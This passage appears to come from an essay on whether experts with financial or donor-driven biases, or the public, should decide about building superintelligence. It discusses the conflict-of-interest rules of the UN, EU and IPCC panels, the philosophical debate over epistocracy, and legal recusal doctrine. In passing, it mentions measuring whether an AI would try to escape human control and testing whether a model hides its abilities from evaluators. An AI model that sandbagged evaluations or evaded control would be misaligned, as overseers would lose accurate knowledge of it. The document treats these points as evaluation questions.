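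Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison with bank examiners a malicious lie, but the point about dismissal is hard to answer. The personal ties are also real. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a breach involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. Defenders of such ties usually say that the field is small and that people who have worked at the companies are well placed to evaluate models. This is probably true, and it means replacing METR with a similar group would not help much.

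A reader of the November assessment has to trust METR about evidence that Anthropic removed. The reader is still deferring to an expert, but one with fewer reasons to be biased. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about the more basic problem that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Accountants, by contrast, check a company's books against agreed standards. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop such standards while it relies on judgments that outsiders can't inspect.

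### The UN's scientific panel

A larger public body might not depend so heavily on one company. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel assesses the evidence on AI each year but has no power to regulate. It is therefore a model for advising governments, and such a body would need far more authority to make decisions about superintelligence.

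According to the UN's FAQ on the panel, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Kahl (2026) adds in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed these declarations before nominating anyone, and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal (withdrawing from a matter in which one has a stake).

The UN's *Panel Members* lists 40 people, five of whom work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank, a Russian bank. About the same share of members have conflicts on a typical American drug advisory committee, where they could rarely change the majority. However, job titles don't show who owns shares or depends on a grant.

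When the panel published its preliminary report in July, the UN (2026) described the panelists as "independent of any government, company or institution". This presumably means that they speak for themselves, since a Google DeepMind employee isn't independent of Google in the ordinary sense.

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the main criticism of the report, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They objected that the report included no declarations of members' interests. It listed its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. The panel also warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

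Tucker and colleagues say that they don't doubt the panel members' integrity and that missing declarations are not evidence of capture. They ask for published interests, a standing committee on conflicts and rules on recusal. Their article ends with its own disclosures that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel and that the website that published the article has taken money from the Omidyar Network. Learning this probably won't make readers think much worse of the argument, which anyone can check against the panel's report.

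A more serious accusation came in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. An acknowledgment that members have conflicts would be less damaging than the headline suggests, since under the UN's own rules, some members are expected to have them. The seriousness of the charge depends on which members have which ties and what the panel did about them. Outsiders could confirm or dismiss it much more easily if the panel published its members' declarations.

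Governments have also objected to the UN's AI panel. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in the appointment of the Russian member, a manager at Sberbank. The Inquirer reports that the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. A panel without company money would not have satisfied either government.

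### Stricter rules in Europe and at the climate panel

The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel with a narrower job, which includes warning regulators about dangerous general-purpose models. Its members must publish their declarations of interests and be independent of every company that provides AI systems, so a Google DeepMind researcher who can advise the UN cannot join the EU panel.

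The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has its authors declare their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews the declarations. The conflict-of-interest policy that governments adopted in 2011 allows an author with an unresolved conflict to take part if the contribution is unique and the panel can manage the conflict, but the panel must then make the conflict public.

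| Panel | Who sees members' declarations | Can staff of the industry concerned take part? |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | The UN | Yes |
| EU panel on AI | Everyone | No |
| IPCC | A committee, except in special cases | Yes, if the committee approves |

The IPCC's policy also separates conflicts of interest from strong opinions, much as Davis and Thompson did. It deals with strong opinions by putting people with different perspectives on the same team. This is a remedy for self-selection, separate from the remedies for conflicts of interest.

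Governments decide the IPCC's rules. The resolution that founded the UN's AI panel left its procedures vague because governments couldn't agree on them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The IPCC gives up some independence in return for clearer rules, since governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The UN says its AI panel's findings don't need such approval.

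### Who is left after recusal

Most of the people who know the newest AI systems best work for the companies that build them, so a panel that excludes them loses knowledge that is hard to replace. The IPCC can usually find a university scientist who knows as much about ice sheets as anyone in industry. A panel on superintelligence would have a much harder time finding someone outside the companies who had seen their unreleased models.

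Recusal works best when a conflict affects only a few decisions. A doctor who consults for one drug company can sit out the vote on that company's drug and still take part in the panel's other decisions. On a panel deciding whether to prohibit superintelligence, every member with shares in a frontier company would have to withdraw from the main question.

Recusal can also make self-selection worse, because removing the people with money at stake can leave a less representative group. In the made-up example of 10,000 graduates, the safety researchers' average estimate of the risk was about 17% and the company staff's was 4.6%. A panel with six typical members from each group would average about 10.7%. If the company members withdrew because they owned shares, the average would rise to 17%, further from the 7.75% average of all the graduates.

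The EU's requirement could have this effect, because it excludes people with ties to AI companies but doesn't automatically exclude people who depend on donors who fear AI. A panel could exclude both groups, but it would then have few specialists left.

The shortage of acceptable experts also means the same people appear on several bodies. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's panel and chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. Kahl notes that Bengio also advises the Alignment Project, a British research fund that awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, for a project he leads. The government says the advisers have no role in choosing grants, but when a member of the House of Lords asked what interests they had declared, its reply did not include that information.

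Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, and each appointment is easy to defend. But if the UN, the EU and Britain all reach similar conclusions about AI risk with help from the same scientist, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that Bengio's concern with existential risk shaped the UN report and displaced questions about human responsibility. Selling all his investments and resigning his other posts would not answer that criticism.

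### Opponents and competent outsiders

If a panel's organisers can't remove strong opinions, they can at least balance them, as the IPCC tries to do. The theory of opposed advisers gives this some support, provided the advisers want different things. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, and competitors would be motivated to find faults. Curi reports that some people think this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. Even if it happened, it would be little help in deciding on a prohibition, since a prohibition would hurt all the reviewers.

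Someone also has to decide what counts as a balanced panel. With eight safety researchers and four company staff, the average estimate in the example would be about 12.7%. With the numbers reversed, it would be 8.7%. The organiser could therefore move the average by four percentage points even if every member were honest. Publishing each side's estimate and the reasons for the gap would be better than publishing an average. Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel for presenting a smooth consensus and noting only that "no member endorses every point".

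Each side could also say in advance what would change its mind. For example, members could agree on a test of whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators and, before anyone runs it, write down what each result would imply. Either side would then find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what later became known as the science court. Specialists on each side of a technical dispute would argue their case and question each other, and scientists from neighbouring fields would judge who was right about the facts. The judges would need enough training to follow the evidence but no prior involvement in the dispute, and they would leave policy decisions to others. For superintelligence, the judges might be statisticians, computer security specialists and engineers who certify aircraft. Company staff could testify but not vote, so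 the panel could use their knowledge while limiting their power over its findings.

Independent panels seem the most promising of the remedies, though nobody has shown that they would work for AI. The judges would need months of study, because a neutral expert who is poorly informed can tell a listener very little. They would also bring biases from their own fields. If the organisers chose them at random but most declined, those who accepted might be the people who already cared about AI, so it would be worth paying enough to persuade indifferent people to accept. The judges would also need to see the companies' confidential evidence, and unless a law gave them that right, they would depend on the companies' permission, as METR does.

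## Whether biased experts are a reason for public decision

A science court would rule only on the facts, so even a perfect panel would not settle who should decide about superintelligence. Critics of deferring to experts often conclude directly from the experts' bias that the public should decide. They could be making a comparative argument, that biased experts would decide worse than the public, or a fairness argument, that nobody should judge their own case, however well they would judge it.

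If AI researchers own shares in the companies whose work they would judge, that is most of the evidence the fairness argument requires. The comparative argument also requires evidence that the shares distort their judgment by more than their knowledge improves it, and that the public wouldn't make worse mistakes.

### Would the public decide better?

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and that whoever decides builds every system they judge safe. The experts make errors at the same invented rates as in the earlier examples, and the public judges about as well as the poorly informed outsider did.

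| Who decides | Safe systems built (of 800) | Dangerous systems built (of 200) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts who gain from reassurance | 760 | 140 |
| Experts who gain from alarm | 240 | 10 |
| The public | 480 | 100 |

The reassuring experts would build 40 additional dangerous systems compared with the public, but also 280 additional safe ones. The public would therefore do better only if one dangerous system did more harm than seven safe ones did good. In that case, the harm from the public's 100 dangerous systems would outweigh the good from its 480 safe ones, and it would be better to build nothing. With these figures, the experts' bias could be a good reason to build nothing, but not to let the public decide.

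If the public approved only 30% of the dangerous systems instead of half, it would be a better choice than the reassuring experts whenever the harm from a dangerous system was between 3.5 and 8 times the benefit from a safe one. The comparative argument therefore depends on how well the public can recognise danger, which critics of the experts seldom discuss.

The public has biases too. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's finding that voters underestimate the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and are too pessimistic about the economy. Someone who thinks AI will make everyone richer could attribute much of the public's worry about AI to these biases. But Caplan identified them by comparing voters' views with economists' views, so his evidence assumes that the economists are right.

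Members of the public also have their own interests. A dying patient might accept a large risk to everyone for a small chance of a cure, while a translator might oppose even a perfectly safe system. In a forum post, freedomandutility argues that selfish majorities are less worrying than selfish experts, because a policy that serves a majority at least benefits more people. This is somewhat reassuring about how society would share the profits from AI, but not about the risk of extinction.

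The best argument for the public's accuracy is that individual errors can cancel out in a large vote. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Mulligan calculates that slightly more than 2,633 voters who are each right 52% of the time would do better than a despot who is right 98% of the time.

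But suppose a misleading advertising campaign persuades 5% of those voters, and the rest judge as before. The average voter is then right only 49.4% of the time, and the majority is right about a quarter of the time. With millions of voters, the majority would almost certainly be wrong. AI companies and safety groups can both pay for campaigns, and most people learn what they know about superintelligence from the experts whose bias is in question. If the public copied the reassuring experts, it would build the same 140 dangerous systems.

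The public could do better than the experts by listening to them and discounting what they say for bias. But this is a reason to take the decision away from the experts only if the public, or whoever acts for it, can do that discounting reasonably well.

The political theorist Samuel Bagg makes a different comparative argument, which doesn't require voters to judge well. He defends elections and universal suffrage because they make it harder for an elite to capture the state and entrench itself. That seems a more plausible reason to keep the decision about superintelligence in public hands, because a small group that controlled such a system might be impossible to remove.

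### Estlund's demographic objection

Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy." Jason Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* defends a moderate version, in which citizens must pass an exam to vote. He concedes that an exam would wrongly exclude some competent people, but points out that voting ages already exclude competent seventeen-year-olds, and few people consider that a terrible injustice. He also concedes that politicians might abuse the exam and that nobody knows whether it would improve decisions, so he suggests trying it in a single American state first. Rule by AI experts could not be tested this cautiously, because a superintelligence built in one state would affect people everywhere else too.

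Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections to epistocracy. People can reasonably disagree about who the most competent citizens are, and the most competent may be biased, even unintentionally. Estlund developed the second of these in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), replying to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. His argument, which he calls the demographic objection, runs roughly as follows:

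1. Education makes people better at ruling, other things being equal.
2. The people who get an education may also tend to share some trait that makes them worse at ruling.
3. The harm from that trait may cancel the benefit of the education.
4. Choosing a group of educated people that is balanced by race, class and gender would remove only the biases that someone has thought of and can measure.
5. A reasonable citizen can therefore doubt that the educated would rule better.
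6. Political power needs a justification that every reasonable citizen could accept, so education can't justify extra votes.

In one of Estlund's examples, educated people turn out, unknown to anyone, to be more sexually frustrated than others, and rule as puritans.

For AI experts, the trait could be a financial stake. Suppose well-informed people make the right decision 70% of the time and everyone else 60% of the time, but a financial stake lowers anyone's rate by 15 percentage points. If 80% of the informed people have a stake and hardly anyone else does, the informed people are right 58% of the time on average. They do worse than the public, even though knowledge improves each member's judgment. The informed group would do better than the public if fewer than two-thirds of its members had a stake.

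Ingham and Wiens argue in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that knowledge can improve people's judgment even if the people who have it judge worse than others. They compare knowledge to statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People on statins may still have more heart disease than other people, because doctors prescribe the drugs to those already at risk. Ingham and Wiens also point out that few citizens have much reason to study politics, so those who do may be partisans looking for arguments for their side.

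Estlund treats self-interest as one case of the demographic objection. If the rulers were a large random sample of the population, their selfishness would do little harm, because their interests would be typical. The danger comes from rulers who share unusual interests, as the staff of a company with $232 billion in employee shares do.

### Suspected biases and proven ones

Mulligan objects that Estlund lets citizens reject a form of government because of a bias that nobody has detected or can even describe. He thinks a reasonable objection needs some evidence, though not proof. He also thinks Estlund's argument would rule out democracy, because a citizen could just as easily suspect that ordinary voters share some hidden fault that cancels the wisdom of crowds. In his view, an objection that defeats every plausible form of government can't be sound.

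According to Mulligan, Estlund answers that unequal voting permanently puts some people under the rule of others, which needs a justification that equal voting does not. Mulligan replies that government agencies already make binding rules with little control from voters. He adds that if the default is the absence of unjustified power, it should be anarchy rather than democracy. Estlund concedes that the demographic objection can't show that equal voting is wiser than the alternatives.

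Ingham and Wiens have a better answer, which makes a weaker claim. They say that anyone who wants to choose rulers for their competence must give a reason to expect better decisions, and that greater knowledge is not enough of a reason when it may go with harmful traits. They don't say that competent voters would decide worse.

Brennan argues in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that the objection rests on doubtful factual assumptions. According to Ingham and Wiens, his main reply is that people mostly don't vote selfishly. Even if that is true, it does little to defend AI experts, because the auditors and sellers' agents in the experiments on conflicts of interest favoured their own side while trying to be accurate. Vandamme (2019) similarly argues in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?* that people who sincerely aim at the common good still tend to see it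 from their own social position.

The case against AI experts largely meets Mulligan's demand for evidence. The experts' shares and grants are on record, and experiments suggest that working for one side changes people's judgment. However, nobody has shown that this distortion outweighs the benefit of the experts' knowledge. The demographic objection therefore defeats the claim that AI experts would decide better simply because they know more, but it does not show that the public would decide better.

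When neither side can prove its case, the existing arrangement tends to get the benefit of the doubt. In debates about voting, that arrangement is democracy, but for superintelligence it is mostly companies deciding for themselves within the law. Defenders of public decision are therefore asking for a change too, and they need more than doubts about experts to justify it.

The objection allows some delegation. Ingham and Wiens would let engineers choose between two designs for a bridge, because traits that correlate with engineering knowledge rarely affect which design an engineer prefers, and the organisers can exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. But excluding everyone with a conflict from a decision about superintelligence would remove most of the people who know frontier systems best.

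### Why judges may not judge their own case

The fairness argument is much older. Orth (2023) traces the maxim that no one can be judge in their own cause to the Corpus Juris Civilis, the collection of Roman law compiled over 1,500 years ago. Esenberg (2010), in *If You Speak Up, Must You Stand Down*, goes back further, to the warning in Deuteronomy that a gift blinds "the eyes of the wise". On this view, wisdom doesn't protect against bias, so knowing more than everyone else doesn't exempt an expert from the rule.

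The position of AI company staff resembles that of Lord Cottenham in Dimes v Grand Junction Canal, an English case from 1852. Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had ruled for a canal company in which he owned shares. The House of Lords set his ruling aside, although nobody there believed that the shares had influenced him. The Lords then upheld a lower judge's decision in the same dispute, so the company won anyway. Cottenham's shares disqualified him from deciding the case even though his result was apparently right.

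In another English case, in 1923, magistrates convicted a motorcyclist of dangerous driving after their clerk had joined them in their private room. The clerk's law firm was acting against the motorcyclist over the same accident. The clerk had said nothing about the case, but the High Court quashed the conviction because justice must be seen to be done. Similarly, American judges must withdraw whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned" (Bayer 2007, *The Rule of Necessity*).

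The appearance of partiality is enough to disqualify a judge partly because actual bias can almost never be proved. Outsiders can't see what influenced a judge, and judges may not know themselves. The losing side also has to live with the verdict, which is easier if it has no reason to suspect the judge. In *Administrative Law Values III*, Daly treats independence as a way to make judges impartial and to have the public see them as impartial.

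The fairness argument therefore avoids the hardest problem with the comparative one. If an Anthropic employee with $6 million in shares is making the decision, other people can reasonably question it, even if the employee is right about superintelligence and the shares haven't affected the employee's opinion.

But the law often makes exceptions. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim "a misleading half-truth", because public law regularly lets institutions judge the extent of their own powers. His essay weighs impartiality against other goods, including expertise. For example, the US Congress sets its own members' pay, but under the Constitution a change takes effect only after the next House election, which gives voters a chance to remove members first. A similar delay before a superintelligence project went ahead would give the public a chance to stop it.

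### When everyone is a party

The maxim is hard to apply to superintelligence because nobody is neutral. The public's survival would depend on the decision too, so the public seems to be judging its own case as much as the experts are.

Under the courts' rule of necessity, a judge with an interest in a case may hear it if almost every other judge has the same interest and nobody could hear it otherwise. Bayer quotes the rule as "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." In 1980, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled on a dispute about federal judges' pay, in which every federal judge had a stake. A defender of technocratic deference could argue that the same rule allows AI experts to decide, since everyone has a stake in human survival.

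The reply is that the rule excuses only an interest that everyone has, so it covers the researchers' wish to survive but not their stock or careers. If every judge in a country had an account at the same bank, one of them could still hear a case against it, but that would be no reason to choose the judge who owned a tenth of the bank.

When there is no neutral judge, letting all the parties decide together at least prevents any one of them from deciding alone, but it doesn't make the result impartial. A majority could accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority, and children and future generations would have no vote.

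It also matters which public decides. American voters would probably receive a large share of the profits from a superintelligence built in California, while the risk would fall on everyone, so to someone in Kenya those voters would have a conflict of interest too. Rost notes that some prominent researchers consider it wrong to build a superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. If that means every person's consent, it amounts to a permanent ban, even for people who want the technology. A vote in each country, or a treaty that many legislatures had to approve, would be more practical but would expose some people to a risk they had rejected.

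### What makes an expert the boss

Estlund's objection to rule by experts would apply even to an expert with no stake in the outcome. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. If it were true, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else just by finding out whether Catholicism was correct. Estlund thinks this is plainly wrong, and that it is still wrong if we replace the Catholics with economists. In his view, expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise.

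Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people about too. If it is arrogant to do this because you know better, he argued, it is even more arrogant to do it when you don't. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* that majorities are bosses. He said that some bosses are legitimate, but that "because I know best" doesn't make them so. Caplan then complained, in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, that Estlund's test came close to assuming from the start that democracy was right.

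Caplan has a point, because most of Estlund's argument depends on which objections count as reasonable, and Estlund leaves that open. But superintelligence is an easier case for Estlund than economics. AI experts disagree greatly about the danger, so a citizen who rejects any one group's claim to know best will usually have other experts on their side. *Authority and Expertise* makes the related argument that in a society with many different values, citizens often have reason to follow different experts, so no single expert has authority over all of them.

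Piero Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, accuses Brennan of confusing competence with trustworthiness. The distinction explains much of the disagreement over whether AI experts should decide. Supporters mostly talk about how much the experts know, while opponents mostly talk about who employs them.

### Three imagined cases

Imagined cases help separate the arguments because we can choose how biased the experts are in each one. The table gives the results and includes Estlund's point about authority as a third argument.

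| Imagined case | Biased experts decide worse | Nobody should judge their own case | Knowing better doesn't give authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased experts all agree | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| Others know the experts' bias and correct it | Mostly fails | Survives | Survives |
| Alarmed experts want a ban and the public doesn't | Probably fails | Survives if the experts have a special stake | Survives |

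In the first case, suppose a thousand experts with no special stake all conclude that a superintelligence would have a 2% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure most diseases, and they all want to build it. These experts are unbiased, and the public is unlikely to have a better estimate.

But the experts' estimate doesn't settle whether to build. A 2% chance of killing about eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths, and someone has to judge whether the cures are worth that. Training in computer science doesn't help much with this judgment. Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that rule by the knowledgeable denies a people the chance to achieve something moral together, which is another reason to let the public decide. This is probably the weakest reason here, since few people would accept a higher risk of extinction just so they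 could choose it themselves.

In the second case, the experts sincerely report half the true risk, and everybody knows it. When they say 5%, the government takes the risk to be 10%, so their bias does no harm while they only advise. If they made the decision themselves and were willing to accept a 5% risk, they would build a system whose true risk was 10%. A law could require them to double their estimates before deciding. The comparative argument would then fail completely, but the fairness argument would still hold, because no court would have let Lord Cottenham hear the canal case on condition that he made his ruling slightly less favourable to the company.

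In the third case, most of the experts are safety researchers whose donors fear AI. The researchers want a ban, but 60% of the public votes to build. Anyone who argues that the public should decide because experts are biased must accept that the project goes ahead.

The comparative argument does little to support public decision, because it probably favours the experts. In the table of who decides, the alarmed experts built 240 fewer safe systems than the public but also 90 fewer dangerous ones. They would therefore decide better than the public if a dangerous system did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a safe one did good. That is a very low threshold for a technology that might kill everyone. Biased experts can thus decide better than the public when their bias leads to the less harmful kind of mistake.

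Supporters of a ban could reply that building superintelligence exposes people who voted against it to a risk of death, while a ban only withholds a benefit. Many people would accept this distinction, though a patient who would have been cured might not. But the distinction is a reason to limit what a majority may do, so anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that the public should decide.

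This case is imaginary, at least in the United States, where most people want more caution. Supporters of a ban can therefore appeal to public opinion without giving up anything they want. The same test applies to people who want experts to decide because they expect experts to say yes. In a recent survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, and anyone who truly wanted to leave the decision to them would have to accept that view.

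### Sharing the decision

The simplest way to divide the decision between experts and the public is for experts to advise and elected representatives to decide. Landa and Pevnick defend representative government as a mild and acceptable form of epistocracy. As Ingham and Wiens summarise the argument, legislators have better reasons than citizens to inform themselves, because a legislator's vote is much more likely to affect the result and voters hold legislators to account. Legislators could question company staff and safety researchers without giving either group a vote. But both groups can lobby them, and the companies have far more money.

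Another possibility is to choose citizens at random and train them. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra proposed this for elections. Ingham and Wiens think it avoids their objection if the sample is large, nearly everyone chosen takes part and the training works, because the group would then resemble the public in everything except its knowledge. They reject Brennan's version, which adds an exam at the end, because people who pass may differ from people who fail in ways that bias the result.

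Such an assembly would be cheap. Paying 1,000 citizens $20,000 each to study superintelligence for a few months would cost $20 million, a fourteenth of what each Anthropic founder received for the shares sold in November. Teaching the citizens would be the hard part, because almost everyone qualified to write the briefing papers and choose the speakers already has an opinion. The organisers could have opposing experts write separate papers and answer each other's, and let the citizens call their own witnesses.

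The Statement on Superintelligence proposes a third arrangement, in which scientists and the public each hold a veto. In the example, if the reassuring experts and the public both had to approve each system, and their errors were unrelated, they would build 456 safe systems and 70 dangerous ones. That is half as many dangerous systems as the experts would build alone, but also 304 fewer safe ones. The public's veto would do less good if the public got its opinions from those experts, and none if it copied them.

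Vandamme would accept a council of experts that advised a legislature or asked it to reconsider a law, but not one that could veto laws. He argues that the more power a council has, the more its members will be tempted to abuse that power and the harder lobbyists will try to capture the council. He distinguishes a council with a veto from a constitutional court, whose judges must justify their rulings by rights that society has already agreed on. The scientists' veto in the Statement falls somewhere between the two, because the scientists would have to judge whether developers could build a superintelligence "safely and controllably". That question is narrower than whether building one is a good idea, but there is no agreed test for it yet.

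The harm an expert veto could do depends on which way the experts lean. Of the 480 safe and 100 dangerous systems the public would approve alone, a veto for the reassuring experts would block only 24 safe ones and stop 30 dangerous ones. A veto for the alarmed experts would stop 95 of the dangerous systems but also block 336 of the safe ones. The experts' leaning also affects whether a veto seems fair. Few people would complain that a company researcher who vetoed a project had judged their own case, since the veto would go against their financial interest, but people could make that complaint about an alarmed researcher whose donors want a ban. One compromise is to let the legislature override the experts' veto after a fixed delay and a second vote. The public's representatives would then keep the final decision but have time to hear why the experts objected.
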